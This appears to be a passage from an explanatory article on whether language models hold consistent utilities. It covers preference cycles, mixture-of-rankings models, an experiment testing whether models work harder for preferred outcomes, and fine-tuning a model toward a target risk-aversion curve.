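Some of the violations were cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

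Random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if their errors are independent and have the same distribution for every item, but they need not if some items have larger errors than others, as in the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Chawla and colleagues' claim that all random utility models satisfy the condition, and so none can explain the data, is therefore too strong. For example, suppose A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and −0.1, and independent normal errors with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. The agent picks A over B almost every time but picks A over C only 64% of the time, although C has the lowest utility. Independent normal errors of any size cannot produce a true cycle, however, so the cycles are stronger evidence against a single utility scale than the milder violations are.

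Random utility models in the broad sense also include agents whose ranking changes from one choice to the next. The researchers propose this as an explanation. In their mixture model, each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, drawn at random with fixed weights. Each ranking has its own logit scale, and there is some chance that the answer is a coin toss instead. Cycles can then arise as in Condorcet's paradox.

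To test the mixture, the researchers repeatedly left out a fifth of the pairs and predicted the choices in those pairs. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single logit scale, and its advantage was greatest for half-lives and moral dilemmas. The effective number of rankings ranged from one to nearly five. For Gemma 4 31B, it was one for the moral dilemmas and the two factual tasks, and about three for jokes.

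DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Cities have only one correct order by size, so the mixture here describes confusion about particular items rather than different sets of values. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several rankings from a single ranking with correlated errors. When a model answers immediately, its logits for a given prompt are fixed and sampling supplies all the randomness, so it does not switch rankings between one answer and the next. For such a model, a mixture can only be a convenient description of how the logits vary from pair to pair.

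If a model's answers do come from several rankings, choice frequencies are a poor measure of the differences in utility between options. They may only measure how much the rankings disagree, as with Thurstone's pooled judgements of a group.

### Working for a preferred outcome

One of Suppes's proposals for comparing preference differences was to ask how much work a person would do for each exchange. Zhou and Ackerman apply a similar idea to language models in their main experiment. After fitting utilities for each model, they asked it to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won a competition. In one version this outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. The outcomes were political policies, or saving people or animals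 of a given kind. Three other language models then judged which piece was better, without seeing the outcomes.

Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). Larger utility gaps made no difference. The models also wrote no better to save 1,000 lives than when the prompt mentioned no outcome. Letting them reason first did not change the result for essays.

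The models could write better when prompted to, and the judges noticed the difference. When the prompt urged a model to try hard, its work won 76.8% of the time against work written without that urging. When the prompt called the model a "world-class" writer, its work won 61.2% of the time against work written when the prompt called it "skilled". When winning would fund something harmful, the model's work won only 40.5% of the time against work with no stated outcome, even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

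The fitted utilities still predict the models' choices between outcomes very well. But an agent with those utilities should try harder for a better prize, if it prefers less effort and effort improves its chance of winning. If it had no such preference, it would always do its best, and urging it on would have no effect. The fitted utilities therefore do not seem to determine how hard the models try. One possible reason is that a model treats the sponsor as fictional, as a person might, but the harmful outcomes came from equally fictional sponsors and still changed the work.

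The utilities do predict some of the models' other answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This again tests only the order of the options. Effort could have provided a separate measure of the gaps between utilities, but it did not vary with their size.

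### Training a utility into a model

Buchanan and Foster also tried to give a model a utility function they had chosen. They used Llama 3.1 8B, whose curve had changed so much with the wording. For thousands of pairs of portfolios, they calculated the logit gap that an agent with a given β would have. They then fine-tuned the model, adjusting its internal parameters until its own logit gaps came close to these targets.

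The researchers trained one version to have a β of 0.0001 and another to have a β of 0.0045. On new pairs of portfolios, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456, and the formula explained more than 99% of the variation in logit gaps. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. By their standard errors, both lie just outside, but the differences are too small to matter for most choices.

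Matching utility gaps was not enough to make the model ignore context. In an earlier attempt at the lower β, the trained model scored only 0.61 on the test with identical portfolios and 0.36 on the test with an irrelevant third one. The researchers then used larger target gaps and penalized the model when it treated the same portfolio differently under A and B, when a worse option changed the odds between the others, and when gaps failed to add up across three portfolios. The scores rose to 0.99 and 0.95.

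A language model can have a nearly stable cardinal utility in a narrow task if someone trains it to have one and penalises violations of the consistency conditions. The evaluation used the same kind of portfolio question as the training, so it did not test whether the new curve would stay about the same if the questions were worded differently, or whether the model would be as cautious when choosing between two jobs.
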